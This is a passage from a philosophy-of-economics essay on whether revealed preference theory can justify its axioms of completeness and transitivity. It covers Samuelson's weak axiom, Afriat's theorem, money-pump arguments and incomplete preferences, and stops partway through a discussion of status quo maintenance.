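# Whether Revealed Preference Theory Can Justify Its Axioms, and What That Means for Inferring Preferences from Choices

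## Preference as judgement and preference as choice

Revealed preference theory is the part of economics that infers people's preferences from their choices. Paul Samuelson began it in 1938 with an article in *Economica*. Hands (2014) points out in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* that it has since become a family of sharply different theories. They share a test of consistency, under which someone who chooses one thing when a second is available should not elsewhere choose the second when the first is available.

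Consistency of this kind is close to what economists mean by rationality. They usually call an agent (a person, household or firm) rational if its preferences are complete, meaning it ranks every pair of options, and transitive, meaning that if it ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C. Economists treat both conditions as axioms, which leaves open why anyone ought to satisfy them. Michael Mandler complains in the introduction to *Economics without Preferences* that his profession tied rational self-interest to the two axioms without ever giving a rigorous argument. Whether such an argument exists depends on what "preference" means, and economists use the word in two ways.

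### The axioms

The basic relation is weak preference. Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y". Everything else follows from it:

| Relation | Symbol | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Strict preference: x is better than y | x ≻ y | x ≽ y, and not y ≽ x |
| Indifference: x and y are equally good | x ∼ y | x ≽ y and y ≽ x |
| x and y are unranked | x ⊥ y | neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x |

Completeness requires that for any two options x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both, so no pair of options falls in the last row of the table. Transitivity requires that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

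Hausman (2023), in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, uses a list to illustrate the axioms' combined effect. Jill writes her options on lined paper, with better options on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. Every option has a place on the page because her preferences are complete, and no option needs two places because they are transitive. If she numbers the lines from the bottom up, the numbers are a utility function, which records positions in her ranking and does not measure pleasure or usefulness.

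An agent has no favourite in either a tie or an unranked pair, but the two can differ when one option improves slightly. The improvement always breaks a tie, while an unranked pair may stay unranked. To see why a tie breaks, suppose x ∼ y, and let x⁺ be a slightly better version of x. Then x⁺ ≽ x and x ≽ y, so by transitivity x⁺ ≽ y. If y ≽ x⁺ also held, then transitivity would give x ≽ x⁺, contradicting the assumption that x⁺ is better than x. So x⁺ ≻ y. By contrast, someone who cannot rank a career in teaching against a career in law may still be unable to rank them after the school adds a hundred pounds to the salary.

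### Why Samuelson started from choices

Samuelson worried about evidence. Economists of the 1870s, including William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras, had explained demand by utility, which they took to be a quantity of pleasure, but nobody could observe it. Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization* that by the 1930s their successors had given up on quantities of pleasure and kept only the ordering of better and worse. They drew this ordering as indifference curves, each joining the bundles of goods that a consumer finds equally good, and they thought observation supported orderings better than it supported quantities of pleasure.

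Samuelson applied their own criticism to them. If introspection cannot establish how utility behaves, it can hardly establish the slope of an indifference curve. And if the only reason to give the curves their usual shape is that it implies plausible demand, then using the curves to explain demand is circular. He wrote that even the most modern analysis of his day showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept".

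Samuelson's remedy was to make an assumption about purchases alone. As Bossert and Suzumura (2009) recount in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, he started from the demand function, which gives the bundle a consumer buys at each combination of prices and income. A single restriction on that function let him derive almost everything that earlier economists had derived from utility.

Textbooks may overstate how far Samuelson meant to banish the mind from economics. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) disputes the common picture of him as a committed behaviourist. Moscati examined Samuelson's work as a doctoral student at Harvard and found that he advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938. In 1948, in a line that Bossert and Suzumura quote, Samuelson wrote that the consumer's market behaviour reveals his preference pattern, "if there is such a consistent pattern". This wording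 fits Moscati's reading, because behaviour can reveal a pattern only if the pattern is something more than the behaviour.

### The weak axiom

Samuelson's restriction is the weak axiom of revealed preference. He stated it for purchases, but it is simpler to state for menus, which are sets of available options. The agent may be willing to take more than one option from a menu, which allows for ties. Under the weak axiom, if the agent is willing to take x but not y from a menu that contains both, the agent is never willing to take y from any menu that contains x.

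Suppose a diner orders soup from the menu {soup, salad, pie}. The next day the kitchen has run out of pie, and the same diner orders salad from {soup, salad}. The two orders break the axiom, because the diner chose soup over salad on the first day and reversed that choice on the second. If the diner had ordered pie on the first day, ordering salad on the second would not have broken the axiom, because choosing pie doesn't reveal a preference between soup and salad.

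The weak axiom compares only two options at a time, so it may not rule out a cycle among three. When the menus are budget sets (all the bundles a consumer can afford at some prices and income), the axiom guarantees transitivity with two goods but not with three or more. Bossert and Suzumura credit the first result to Rose in 1958 and the second to Gale in 1960. Hendrik Houthakker had already proposed a stronger axiom in 1950, which covers chains of purchases of any length.

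Kenneth Arrow found a simpler approach in 1959. He assumed that the agent chooses from every finite menu, in which case the weak axiom alone guarantees that a preference ranking explains the choices. Amartya Sen showed in 1971 that menus of two and three options are enough. Schenone (2023) calls the result foundational and states in modern form that choices satisfy the weak axiom if and only if there is a complete and transitive ranking such that the agent always chooses the highest-ranked options on the menu.

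Completeness and transitivity follow from different assumptions. Let x rank at least as high as y if the agent is willing to take x from {x, y}. The theory requires the agent to take something from every menu, so every pair is ranked, and completeness needs no further assumption. Transitivity depends on the weak axiom. Suppose the agent takes only x from {x, y}, only y from {y, z}, and only z from {x, z}, and is then offered all three. Taking x would violate the weak axiom, because z is available and the agent took only z from {x, z}. Taking y would violate it because the agent took only x from {x, y}, and taking z would violate it because the agent took only y from {y, z}. The agent has to take one of the three, so no agent who obeys the axiom can choose in a cycle. A similar argument covers ties.

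The menu of three is necessary here. An observer who saw only choices from the three pairs would find a cycle but no violation of the weak axiom, because no two options appear together on more than one menu. Shops do not offer menus of exactly three baskets. *On the Necessity of Pairs and Triplets for the Equivalence between Rationality* (He, 2012) notes that many well-known results depend on these small menus and derives other conditions under which the familiar axioms are equivalent. Sen, however, argued in 1973 that if economists use the weak axiom to interpret choices, rather than as a hypothesis to verify, they have no reason to confine it to budget sets.

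### Budget data and Afriat's theorem

A record of actual purchases covers only a finite number of budgets. The condition that fits such data is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, and *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys its consequences. Suppose the record gives the prices pᵗ and the bundle xᵗ that the consumer bought on each occasion t from 1 to T. If another bundle y would have cost no more (pᵗ·y ≤ pᵗ·xᵗ), the purchase reveals xᵗ to be at least as good as y. If y would have cost less, the purchase reveals xᵗ to be better, because the consumer could have had y and money left over. The axiom rules out every chain in which each purchase reveals its bundle to be at least as good as the next one, and the last purchase reveals its bundle to be better than the first bundle.

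Two purchases can violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose bread costs 2 a loaf and milk costs 1 a pint, and a consumer buys four loaves and one pint for 9. A week later the prices are swapped, and the consumer buys one loaf and four pints, again for 9. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost 6. The consumer has therefore revealed a preference for each basket over the other, and no ranking in which more is better is consistent with both purchases.

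The proviso about more being better matters. A consumer who was indifferent among all bundles might buy anything, so universal indifference fits every record that anyone could collect, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out. To get a test at all, they require preferences to be locally non-satiated, which means that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is a better one. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the following four statements then stand or fall together:

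1. Some complete, transitive and locally non-satiated ranking accounts for the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy the generalized axiom.
3. There are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ such that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for all occasions s and t.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function accounts for the purchases.

The third statement makes the theorem practical because a computer can search for the numbers by linear programming. Once it has them, U(x) = minₜ [uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ)] is a utility function that fits the record, where uᵗ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies the same inequalities to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. The agent there is a radar. A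 drone varies its manoeuvres, which serve as prices, and an observer checks whether the radar's responses could come from maximizing some utility function. The method recovers a set of utility functions, since any increasing transformation of one that fits will also fit.

### What the theorems leave open

Arrow, Sen and Afriat proved that choices pass a test of consistency exactly when some complete and transitive ranking accounts for them. These equivalences give no reason to accept either side. A sceptic who doubts that rational agents must have such a ranking will doubt, on the same grounds, that they must obey the weak axiom. Replying that choices should be consistent because the agent has a ranking to follow assumes what the sceptic questions. A justification needs independent support, such as a harm to agents who violate the axioms. It also needs to settle what x ≽ y means.

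On one reading, a preference is the agent's judgement that x is at least as good as y for its own aims. This is a judged preference, which Mandler calls a psychological preference. On the other reading, a preference is a choice, regardless of how the agent judges the options. This is revealed preference in the strict sense. Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green present the two as alternative approaches in their standard graduate textbook. In a passage that Hands quotes, they commend the choice-based approach for making assumptions about things that can be observed directly.

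Hausman thinks that the theorems have misled economists into conflating preference as judgement with preference as choice. The Arrow and Sen result establishes that a consistent agent acts as if it were maximizing some ranking. It does not establish that the ranking is the agent's own view of the options, and sometimes it plainly isn't. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. Eloping with her was still possible, so the choice definition implies that he prefers death to eloping with her.

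A defender can answer that economists are free to use "preference" as a technical term for whatever choices reveal, including Romeo's. Hausman replies that they do not use it that way. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy prefers that Elizabeth accept his proposal. A game theorist who wants to predict whether he will propose needs to know this, but Darcy cannot choose whether she accepts. One could define his preference by what he would choose if it were up to him, but hypothetical choices are no easier to observe than judgements, so the choice-based approach loses the advantage that the textbook claims for it.

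These objections seem sound, but Romeo's case depends on a false belief. If someone had told him about the sleeping potion, his choice and his judgement would have agreed. The gap between choice and judgement is deeper when an agent knows everything relevant and still has no judgement to reveal. Mandler's *A difficult choice in preference theory* (2001) draws on such cases to argue that the two meanings of preference support different axioms.

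### A collector and three paintings

Take a collector who rates paintings from the same period for beauty, a, and for historical interest, b. Two ways of weighing these qualities seem reasonable to the collector. One counts beauty three times as heavily (3a + b), the other counts historical interest three times as heavily (a + 3b). The collector judges one painting better than another only if both weightings agree. Three paintings are for sale:

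| Painting | Beauty (a) | Historical interest (b) | 3a + b | a + 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| z | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| x | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

Painting z ranks above w under both weightings, so the collector judges z better than w. Painting x comes first of the three if beauty counts for more and last if historical interest does, so the collector does not rank it against either w or z. Mandler describes agents of this type, who find several complete rankings reasonable and judge one option better than another only when all those rankings agree. Similarly, in his example, one bundle contains slightly more of both goods than another, and the agent does not rank either against a third.

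The collector's judgements are transitive but incomplete. Any judgements formed by this rule are transitive, because if both weightings put one painting at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, both put the first at least as high as the third.

The collector is not indifferent between w and x either. If they were equally good, then z, which is better than w, would also have to be better than x, and the collector does not judge that it is. Averaging the two weightings would produce a complete ranking, with scores of 16 for w, 20 for z and 16 for x, but the average is a third weighting, 2a + 2b, which the collector has not adopted. The collector has also seen all three paintings and knows every number in the table, so the gap is not due to missing facts about them.

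Suppose a dealer offers x and z and insists that the collector take one today. The collector takes x. An observer who defines preference by choice will say the collector prefers x to z, even though the collector still thinks neither painting is better.

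## Transitivity: what the money pump shows

The collector's rule guarantees transitive judgements, but people who judge in other ways can form cyclic preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same to her, she prefers the one with less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

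### The pump and its premises

The usual argument that such a cycle is irrational is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds individually acceptable but that leaves her worse off than she could have been. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example in 1955. Suppose the coffee drinker has a one-lump cup and 10 coins, and will pay a coin to exchange her cup for one she prefers.

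| Swap | She gives up | She receives | Coins left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | one lump | 10 |
| 1 | one lump | three lumps | 9 |
| 2 | three lumps | two lumps | 8 |
| 3 | two lumps | one lump | 7 |

After three swaps she has the cup she started with and is 3 coins poorer. The dealer can then begin again.

The argument needs several premises besides cyclic preferences. The drinker must be willing to pay a little for what she prefers. Gustafsson argues that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so a small enough payment doesn't change the preference. The drinker must also decide on each offer as if it were the last, and her preferences must stay the same throughout. Knowingly paying for something she could have kept for free must be a sign of irrationality. The cup with 7 coins is a dominated outcome because she judges it worse than the cup with 10.

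Gustafsson argues that the possibility of a pump is enough to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, even if nobody meets such dealers, because whether someone's preferences are rational can't depend on whom she happens to meet. On his view, the lost coins are evidence of a fault already present in her preferences. He does not claim that people with cyclic preferences tend to lose money.

### An agent who looks ahead

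The premise that she decides offer by offer is the easiest to attack. Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that an agent who foresees the whole series of offers can stop. The drinker can work backwards from the last swap. If she held the two-lump cup, she would pay to exchange it for one lump. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave her with one lump and 7 coins, instead of three lumps and 9 coins. She prefers three lumps to one, so she stops after the first swap, having paid one coin for a cup she prefers to her old one.

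Wlodek Rabinowicz answered in 2000 with a pump in which the dealer repeats any offer she refuses. It catches agents who reason backwards, but only if they would go on trusting their own rationality after making an irrational move, and critics found that implausible. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed the weakness. In their version the drinker again starts with the one-lump cup and knows in advance that the dealer will make up to three offers. Accepting any of them ends the trading:

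1. Pay one coin to keep the one-lump cup.
2. Exchange it for two lumps, free of charge.
3. Exchange it for three lumps, free of charge.

She would accept the last offer if she reached it, because she prefers three lumps to one. Refusing the two-lump cup would therefore leave her with three lumps, and she prefers two, so she would accept the two-lump cup if she got that far. So her opening choice is between having one lump and losing a coin, and having two lumps and keeping the coin. She prefers one lump even at that price, so she pays, although she knows she could keep both the cup and the coin by refusing every offer.

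This time the backward reasoning doesn't depend on what she would do after an irrational choice. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first two offers. She would then still be rational at the third and would take the three-lump cup. But she could foresee this when she refused the two-lump cup, which she prefers to the three-lump one. So refusing the second offer was irrational, and the same reasoning applies to refusing the first. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also extend the series of offers so that someone whose preferences stay cyclic despite differences of a cent pays more than a million dollars to keep what she had.

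She might still escape by adopting a plan to refuse every offer and sticking to it. Gustafsson answers that when she is offered the three-lump cup, she judges it better than the cup in her hand, so refusing it means acting against her own judgement. If adopting the plan changed her judgement, she escaped by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is what the argument was meant to support. This answer is harder to defend for someone who cares about keeping to plans for its own sake. Gustafsson has to call that concern irrational, and he admits that this restricts what people may want as well as how their wants fit together. Most people with cyclic preferences presumably have no such concern, so the answer holds for them.

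Some philosophers have tried to avoid disputes about foresight and resolve by having the agent face all the trades at once. Levy argues in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that parallel objections apply to this version. The sequential pump with foresight therefore seems the best version to rely on.

### Cycles that seem reasonable

Some cycles have sensible origins, and Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that they can be rational. His example is Fred, who is choosing lunch. Pizza costs $2, spaghetti $4 and saltimbocca $6. A difference of $2 hardly matters to Fred, but a difference of $4 does. Baumann scores each pair by adding what Fred gains or loses in taste to what he gains or loses on price:

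| Comparison | Taste | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti instead of pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca instead of spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza instead of saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every total is positive, so for every option Fred considers, he likes another one better. Baumann agrees that someone who cares only about taste and prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana is irrational. But Fred's preferences form a cycle for two ordinary reasons: he cares about more than one thing, and doubling a price difference much more than doubles its importance to him. Baumann concludes that Fred can't do better and so has no duty to do so.

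Baumann replies to the money pump that a rational person would see where the deal led and refuse it. That works against the original pump but not against Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's version. If Fred has the pizza, a dealer can offer to let him keep it for a cent, then offer to swap it for the saltimbocca, then offer the spaghetti, each at its usual price. Fred sees the whole series, works out that he would end up with the saltimbocca if he refused to pay, and pays the cent.

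Baumann has a better reply. The pump, he argues, presupposes that Fred could avoid the cycle. If what Fred values forces it on him, the pump shows at most that people can be irrational without being at fault. To answer this, one needs a reason to think something is wrong with the cycle apart from the lost cent, and Baumann supplies one himself when he discusses dominance. Dominance is the principle that if one gamble gives you something you prefer however chance turns out, you should prefer that gamble. Suppose the roll of a die decides which lunch Fred may buy:

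| Roll | Voucher 1 | Voucher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | saltimbocca | spaghetti |
| 3 or 4 | spaghetti | pizza |
| 5 or 6 | pizza | saltimbocca |

Fred prefers the lunch on voucher 1 whatever the roll, so by dominance he should prefer voucher 1. Yet both vouchers give him the same three lunches with the same chances. Baumann calls this result implausible and proposes to modify dominance, though he leaves the details open. That gives up a lot to defend Fred, because dominance looks at least as secure as the claim that he has done nothing wrong.

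Judged preferences face a further difficulty, because John Broome has argued that "better than" is transitive simply by being a comparative, like "longer than". Baumann suggests two replies. People may prefer what is worse because they don't know it is worse, or which option is better may depend on which two are being compared. The first reply doesn't work for judged preferences, which are by definition judgements about which option is better. The second would let Fred's judgements form a cycle, but he could not then use them to decide what to eat when all three lunches are on offer. Baumann accepts this and advises Fred to pick one.

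Veit (2024) argues in *What to make of intransitive preferences?* that the dispute rests on a mistake, because no single true theory of rationality could settle whether the axiom holds. Economists need transitivity to assign utilities, but psychologists and biologists often describe behaviour better without it, and Veit thinks each field should use the models that suit its purpose. His main example is a model by Alasdair Houston and colleagues of an animal trying to survive the winter. The animal chooses among three ways of foraging that offer equally nutritious food but differ in the risk from predators and the chance of finding food. When its energy reserves are middling, the strategy that gives it the best chance of survival includes intransitive choices. Veit considers this a better answer to the money pump than the usual ones because it assesses the whole strategy, outside of which single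 choices may look irrational.

The foraging model shows that choices can be intransitive for a good reason. But it compares strategies by the chance of survival, and chances are numbers, which are ordered transitively. The animal's choices among means are therefore intransitive, but the ranking of the ends they serve is still transitive. One can accept Veit's pluralism about models and still ask whether an agent's judgements about what serves its own aims ought to be transitive. That question specifies a purpose, and for that purpose the pump and the vouchers count as evidence.

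### Cycles that contain ties

So far every step in the cycle has been a strict preference. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, objects that the classic pump therefore does not fully defend transitivity, which also rules out patterns that include indifference. For example, a second coffee drinker cares about taste and money but not about her sugar intake. Cups x, y and z contain one, two and three lumps of sugar. She finds x and y equally good because they taste the same to her, and likewise y and z, but she prefers z to x. Transitivity would require x to be at least as good as z.

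The earlier pump fails against her, since a dealer can't count on her to swap one cup for another that she likes no better. Gustafsson's solution is to turn the ties into strict preferences by means of small prices. Suppose she would pay more than 2 coins to have z instead of x. The dealer asks nothing for x, 1 coin for y and 2 coins for z. Then:

- she prefers x to y at 1 coin, because the cups are equally good and x is cheaper;
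- she prefers y at 1 coin to z at 2 coins, for the same reason;
- she prefers z at 2 coins to x, because she would have paid more.

This is a strict cycle, so the dealer can proceed as before. While she holds x, he offers to let her keep it for half a coin, then offers y for 1 coin, then z for 2. She reasons backwards: she would take z at the last offer, so she would take y at the one before, and she prefers keeping x for half a coin to buying y for a whole one. She therefore accepts the first offer and pays half a coin for a cup she already had.

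This argument depends on the assumption that a small difference in price breaks a tie. The earlier proof that a small improvement breaks a tie used transitivity, so relying on it here would be circular. Gustafsson concedes that the assumption is a special case of what he is trying to establish. He considers a traveller who says she is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a trip to Boston, whether the Boston trip is free or costs $1, though she prefers the free Boston trip to the $1 one. If her attitude is rational, the assumption is false. Gustafsson replies that if indifference persists despite small costs, it behaves like a failure to rank the options, and he has a separate money pump for agents who fail to rank.

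A simpler answer is that judging two things equally good means judging that any small advantage to one would settle the choice. By that standard, the traveller has mistakenly called two unranked trips a tie. The coffee drinker's ties are real because she cares only about taste and money, so when two cups taste the same to her, she will take the cheaper one.

Gustafsson's other method avoids small payments and uses gambles instead. Mongin called an early form of it, from 2010, the most interesting attempt of its kind so far. Someone draws a ball that may be red, white or blue, and the colour decides which cup the drinker gets:

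| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | z | x | y |
| G₂ | x | y | z |
| G₃ | y | z | x |

On red, G₁ gives her z and G₂ gives her x, and she prefers z to x. On white and blue, the two gambles give her cups she finds equally good. G₁ is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so by a slightly stronger form of dominance she should prefer it. By the same reasoning, she should prefer G₂ to G₃, and G₃ to G₁. This leaves no ties among the gambles, so the dealer can run his pump on them. Baumann would resist this argument, since he wants to modify this kind of principle. But anyone who keeps the principle has an argument against the milder pattern that doesn't assume that small prices break ties.

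Both methods fail if x and y are unranked rather than tied. The drinker may still be unable to rank them after a coin is taken off the price of one, so the first line of the strict cycle no longer follows. In the table, G₁ is no longer at least as good as G₂ on white, so dominance does not apply.

### When options may be unranked

Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the pump for transitivity fails if rational people may have incomplete preferences, but works if their preferences may be indeterminate but must be complete. His example is someone comparing a career as a clarinettist with a career in law, who does not want to judge either to be at least as good as the other. Her preferences could be incomplete, meaning that she has no ranking of the two careers, or indeterminate, meaning that she ranks one higher or finds them equal but nothing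 settles which. In *Money-Pump Arguments* he therefore argues for completeness first, using the separate pump just mentioned, and relies on it in his argument for transitivity.

For those who reject completeness, Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposes a condition weaker than transitivity, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. If each option in a chain is at least as good as the next (x₁ ≽ x₂ ≽ … ≽ xₙ), transitivity requires that x₁ ≽ xₙ. Suzumura consistency requires only that xₙ is not strictly better than x₁, so the two may be unranked. This still rules out Fred's cycle and those of both coffee drinkers. If an agent ranks every pair, the two conditions are equivalent. Suzumura proved that a ranking with gaps satisfies his condition exactly when it can be extended to a complete and transitive one.

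Bradley thinks this is all that rationality requires, because transitivity can force a comparison on someone who has no basis for making it. He imagines a teacher who knows her pupils' marks only as ranges:

| Pupil | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two pupils as on a par in a subject if their ranges overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is clearly ahead in maths and on a par with him in English. She ranks Bob and Carol equal because each is ahead in one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, and she leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann at least as high as Carol, since she ranks Ann above Bob and Bob equal to Carol. Bradley thinks she may draw that conclusion but doesn't have to.

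The example is less persuasive than it looks, because Bob and Carol are probably not tied. If Bob's English range moved up by a mark, he would still be ahead in one subject and behind in the other, and the teacher's method would give the same result. A small improvement would break a tie, so by this test the two are unranked. The only ranking left is then Ann above Bob, which does not violate transitivity.

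Suppose instead that the tie is real. Then another pupil, Ben, who is slightly better than Bob but still clearly behind Ann, must be better than Carol. The teacher has Carol on her quiz team and replaces her only with someone she judges better. A colleague offers her Ann. She can't rank Ann against Carol, so she declines. The colleague then offers Ben, and she accepts. She has ended up with a dominated outcome, because she has Ben after turning down Ann, whom she judges better. A teacher with the same habit but transitive judgements would have accepted Ann at once, because if Ann is better than Ben and Ben is better than Carol, Ann is better than Carol. Bradley's teacher could also avoid the loss by looking ahead or by remembering whom she had turned down. Still, the example gives a reason to want full transitivity, and that reason does not assume completeness.

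Bradley's own rule for choosing also supports transitivity. The agent crosses off every option that is worse than another on the menu, then every option equal to one already crossed off, and repeats this second step until no more can be crossed off. Something is guaranteed to remain on every finite menu if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. If only Ann and Carol are available, the teacher may choose either. If Bob is available too, he is crossed off because Ann is better, and Carol is crossed off because she is equal to Bob, so only Ann remains. But the teacher knows about Bob even when he is unavailable, so it is hard to see why she should conclude that Ann is better than Carol only when he is on the menu.

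For judged preference, then, the case for Suzumura consistency is strong. Gustafsson's pumps against cycles, with or without ties, work even if the agent leaves some pairs unranked. They assume that she reasons backwards, that options she has already lost should not affect her choice, and either that small costs break ties or that dominance holds. No pump forces her to accept full transitivity if she may leave options unranked. The case for full transitivity rests on avoidable losses like the teacher's and on what "better" means. Agents who judge by the collector's rule automatically have transitive preferences, but their choices need not be transitive. The collector could take painting x over z, z over w and w over x, having judged only that z is better than w.

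## Completeness: whether options can stay unranked without harm

The collector leaves painting x unranked against both z and w. Economists could once explain why nobody should have such gaps. As Mandler points out in the *Introduction* to *Economics without Preferences*, when they took utility to be a quantity of pleasure, ranking two options only meant finding which gave more pleasure. They later abandoned this view of utility and kept completeness without the explanation. They also made the comparisons much harder. Jevons wrote about dividing up food on an ocean voyage, whereas the agents in today's models compare lifetime consumption plans that cover every contingency.

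Difficulty alone is a weak objection to completeness, though. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson compares a person with preferences to a calculator, which doesn't store the answer to every sum but has a method for working it out. On his view, completeness requires only a method that would rank any two options if the person compared them. The collector's method produces no ranking of x and z. So critics of completeness need to show that a sensible method can leave options unranked without harming the person who uses it.

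### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that judgements can leave options unranked goes back to Ronald de Sousa in 1974, and Ruth Chang has done the most to develop it. Raleigh (2023), in *The Argument from Small Improvement Is a Red Herring*, sets it out using Chang's example of a choice between careers as a corporate lawyer and a philosopher. Here a is the legal career, a⁺ is the same career with $1,000 more in salary, and b is the philosophical career.

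1. Neither a nor b is better than the other.
2. a⁺ is better than a.
3. a⁺ is not better than b.
4. If a and b were equally good, a⁺ would be better than b.
5. So a and b are not equally good (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So a and b are unranked (from 1 and 5).

The first three premises describe the chooser's judgements, and Chang expects readers to find them reasonable. The fourth follows from transitivity, by the earlier proof that a small improvement breaks a tie. The collector's judgements have the same form, where w corresponds to a, z to a⁺ and x to b.

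Raleigh objects that a defender of completeness can use the same premises to reject transitivity instead. If every pair must be ranked, then premise 1 makes a and b equally good. By premises 2 and 3, a⁺ is better than a but not better than b, so transitivity fails. The example shows that these judgements are inconsistent with the two axioms together, but it doesn't establish which axiom to drop. Raleigh concludes that the argument persuades only people who already have separate reasons to trust transitivity more than completeness.

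Raleigh shows that some versions of the argument rely on transitivity even though they appear not to. Chang's version assumes that if two things are equally good, one can replace the other in any comparison, which implies the fourth premise. Messerli and Reuter write "a = b" and then substitute one letter for the other. Logic allows this when both letters name the same thing, but two equally good careers are different things, so the substitution needs the same assumption as Chang's.

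Raleigh is right about the logic. For judged preference, the separate reasons he asks for are the meaning of "better" and the avoidable losses that people with intransitive judgements suffer. And if "equally good" means that any small advantage would settle the choice, the fourth premise is true by definition, so we can't reverse the argument to reject it.

One could use "indifferent" more loosely, for any pair in which neither option is better. Calling x indifferent to both w and z would make the collector's judgements complete but intransitive, since z is better than w. Mandler thinks the choice of label matters little. Under either label, the collector's judgements violate completeness or transitivity.

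Donald Regan, whom Raleigh also discusses, rejects the first three premises taken together. He argues that a fully rational person would never form those judgements and would say only that she is uncertain how the careers compare. This is often right about careers, because people know little about how their lives in them would go. It fits the collector less well, because the collector knows every rating and could be uncertain only about which weighting is correct. That uncertainty presupposes that one weighting is correct for the collector's aims, but those aims don't single one out. Regan therefore needs a reason to believe that a hidden answer always exists. Mandler denies that one always does, because even a well-informed agent who hesitates between clear options may have no true preference.

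### How reasonable rankings leave gaps

The small-improvement argument shows that a gap exists, but not why. The collector's gaps come from two reasonable weightings that disagree, and *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler, 2025) shows how incomplete preferences in general can arise from such conflicts.

On this account, a painting ties with z only if it scores 20 under both weightings. The only ratings that give both 3a + b = 20 and a + 3b = 20 are a = 5 and b = 5. The collector is therefore indifferent only between paintings with identical ratings, while many paintings are unranked against z.

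Mandler uses this to explain a common conversation. Jamie and Pat are choosing a film, and each tells the other to decide because they are indifferent. In the standard model, such ties should be rare, since an indifference curve is a thin line through the space of options. Gaps in a person's ranking cover wide areas, so they can be as common as these conversations. Politeness could also explain some of the conversations, but not why people hesitate when choosing alone.

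The collector can still make trade-offs despite gaps in the ranking, but the terms depend on the direction of the trade. Suppose the collector owns z and is offered a painting with one point less historical interest. The collector will accept only if it has at least three more points of beauty, the rate set by the weighting that favours history. For a painting with one point more historical interest, the collector will give up at most a third of a point of beauty, the rate set by the weighting that favours beauty. Mandler notes that the agent needs to consult only the less favourable ranking each time, because a trade that is an improvement on that ranking is also an improvement on the other. On his account, people who demand much more to sell a thing than they would pay to buy it may be doing the same, without feeling losses more keenly than gains.

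An agent with conflicting rankings can still reach a complete one. Mandler also describes cautious agents who judge each option by its lowest score. The lowest scores are 20 for z, 16 for w and 10 for x, so a cautious collector would have a complete ranking. But this method compares scores under one weighting with scores under the other. If the collector doubled every score under a + 3b, the ranking under that weighting wouldn't change, but x's lowest score would rise to 20 and x would tie with z. To use the method, the collector must therefore decide how much a point on one scale is worth on the other. That is much like the question the two weightings left open, so the complete ranking depends on a new decision and doesn't reveal a judgement the collector had already made.

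### Trading across a gap

Leaving paintings unranked can leave the collector worse off if the collector treats every swap between them as harmless. Suppose the collector owns z, and a dealer offers x for z, then w for x. Neither pair is ranked, so the collector accepts both swaps and ends up with w, which is worse than z under both weightings.

The money pump for transitivity worked because the coffee drinker preferred the cups she was offered, but the collector had no reason to make either swap and could have refused both. Mandler's remedy is status quo maintenance, a rule under which people keep what they have unless they are offered something they judge better. Under this rule, the collector refuses x and keeps z.

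The rule ensures that the collector never ends up with a painting worse than the first. Every swap is to a painting the collector judges better, and those judgements are transitive, so the last painting is either the first one or better than it. Mandler makes the stronger claim in the *Introduction* that an agent who refuses unranked swaps and accepts every preferred one will never end up with something worse than another trading strategy would have produced.

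This holds if the dealer offers the paintings one at a time, each in exchange for whatever the collector then owns. Suppose the collector ended up with a painting h, although the dealer had offered a better one, o. Every painting the collector had owned was h or worse than h. So when the dealer offered o, it was better than the painting the collector then had, and the collector had to take it under the rule. From then on, the collector would have owned o or something better, and could not have ended up with h.

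### When keeping what one has is costly

The claim fails if the offers depend on earlier swaps. Suppose the collector owns w, and the dealer offers x for it. The dealer also has z, but will exchange it only for x. A collector who follows status quo maintenance refuses x, because x is not better than w, and so cannot get z, which is better than w.

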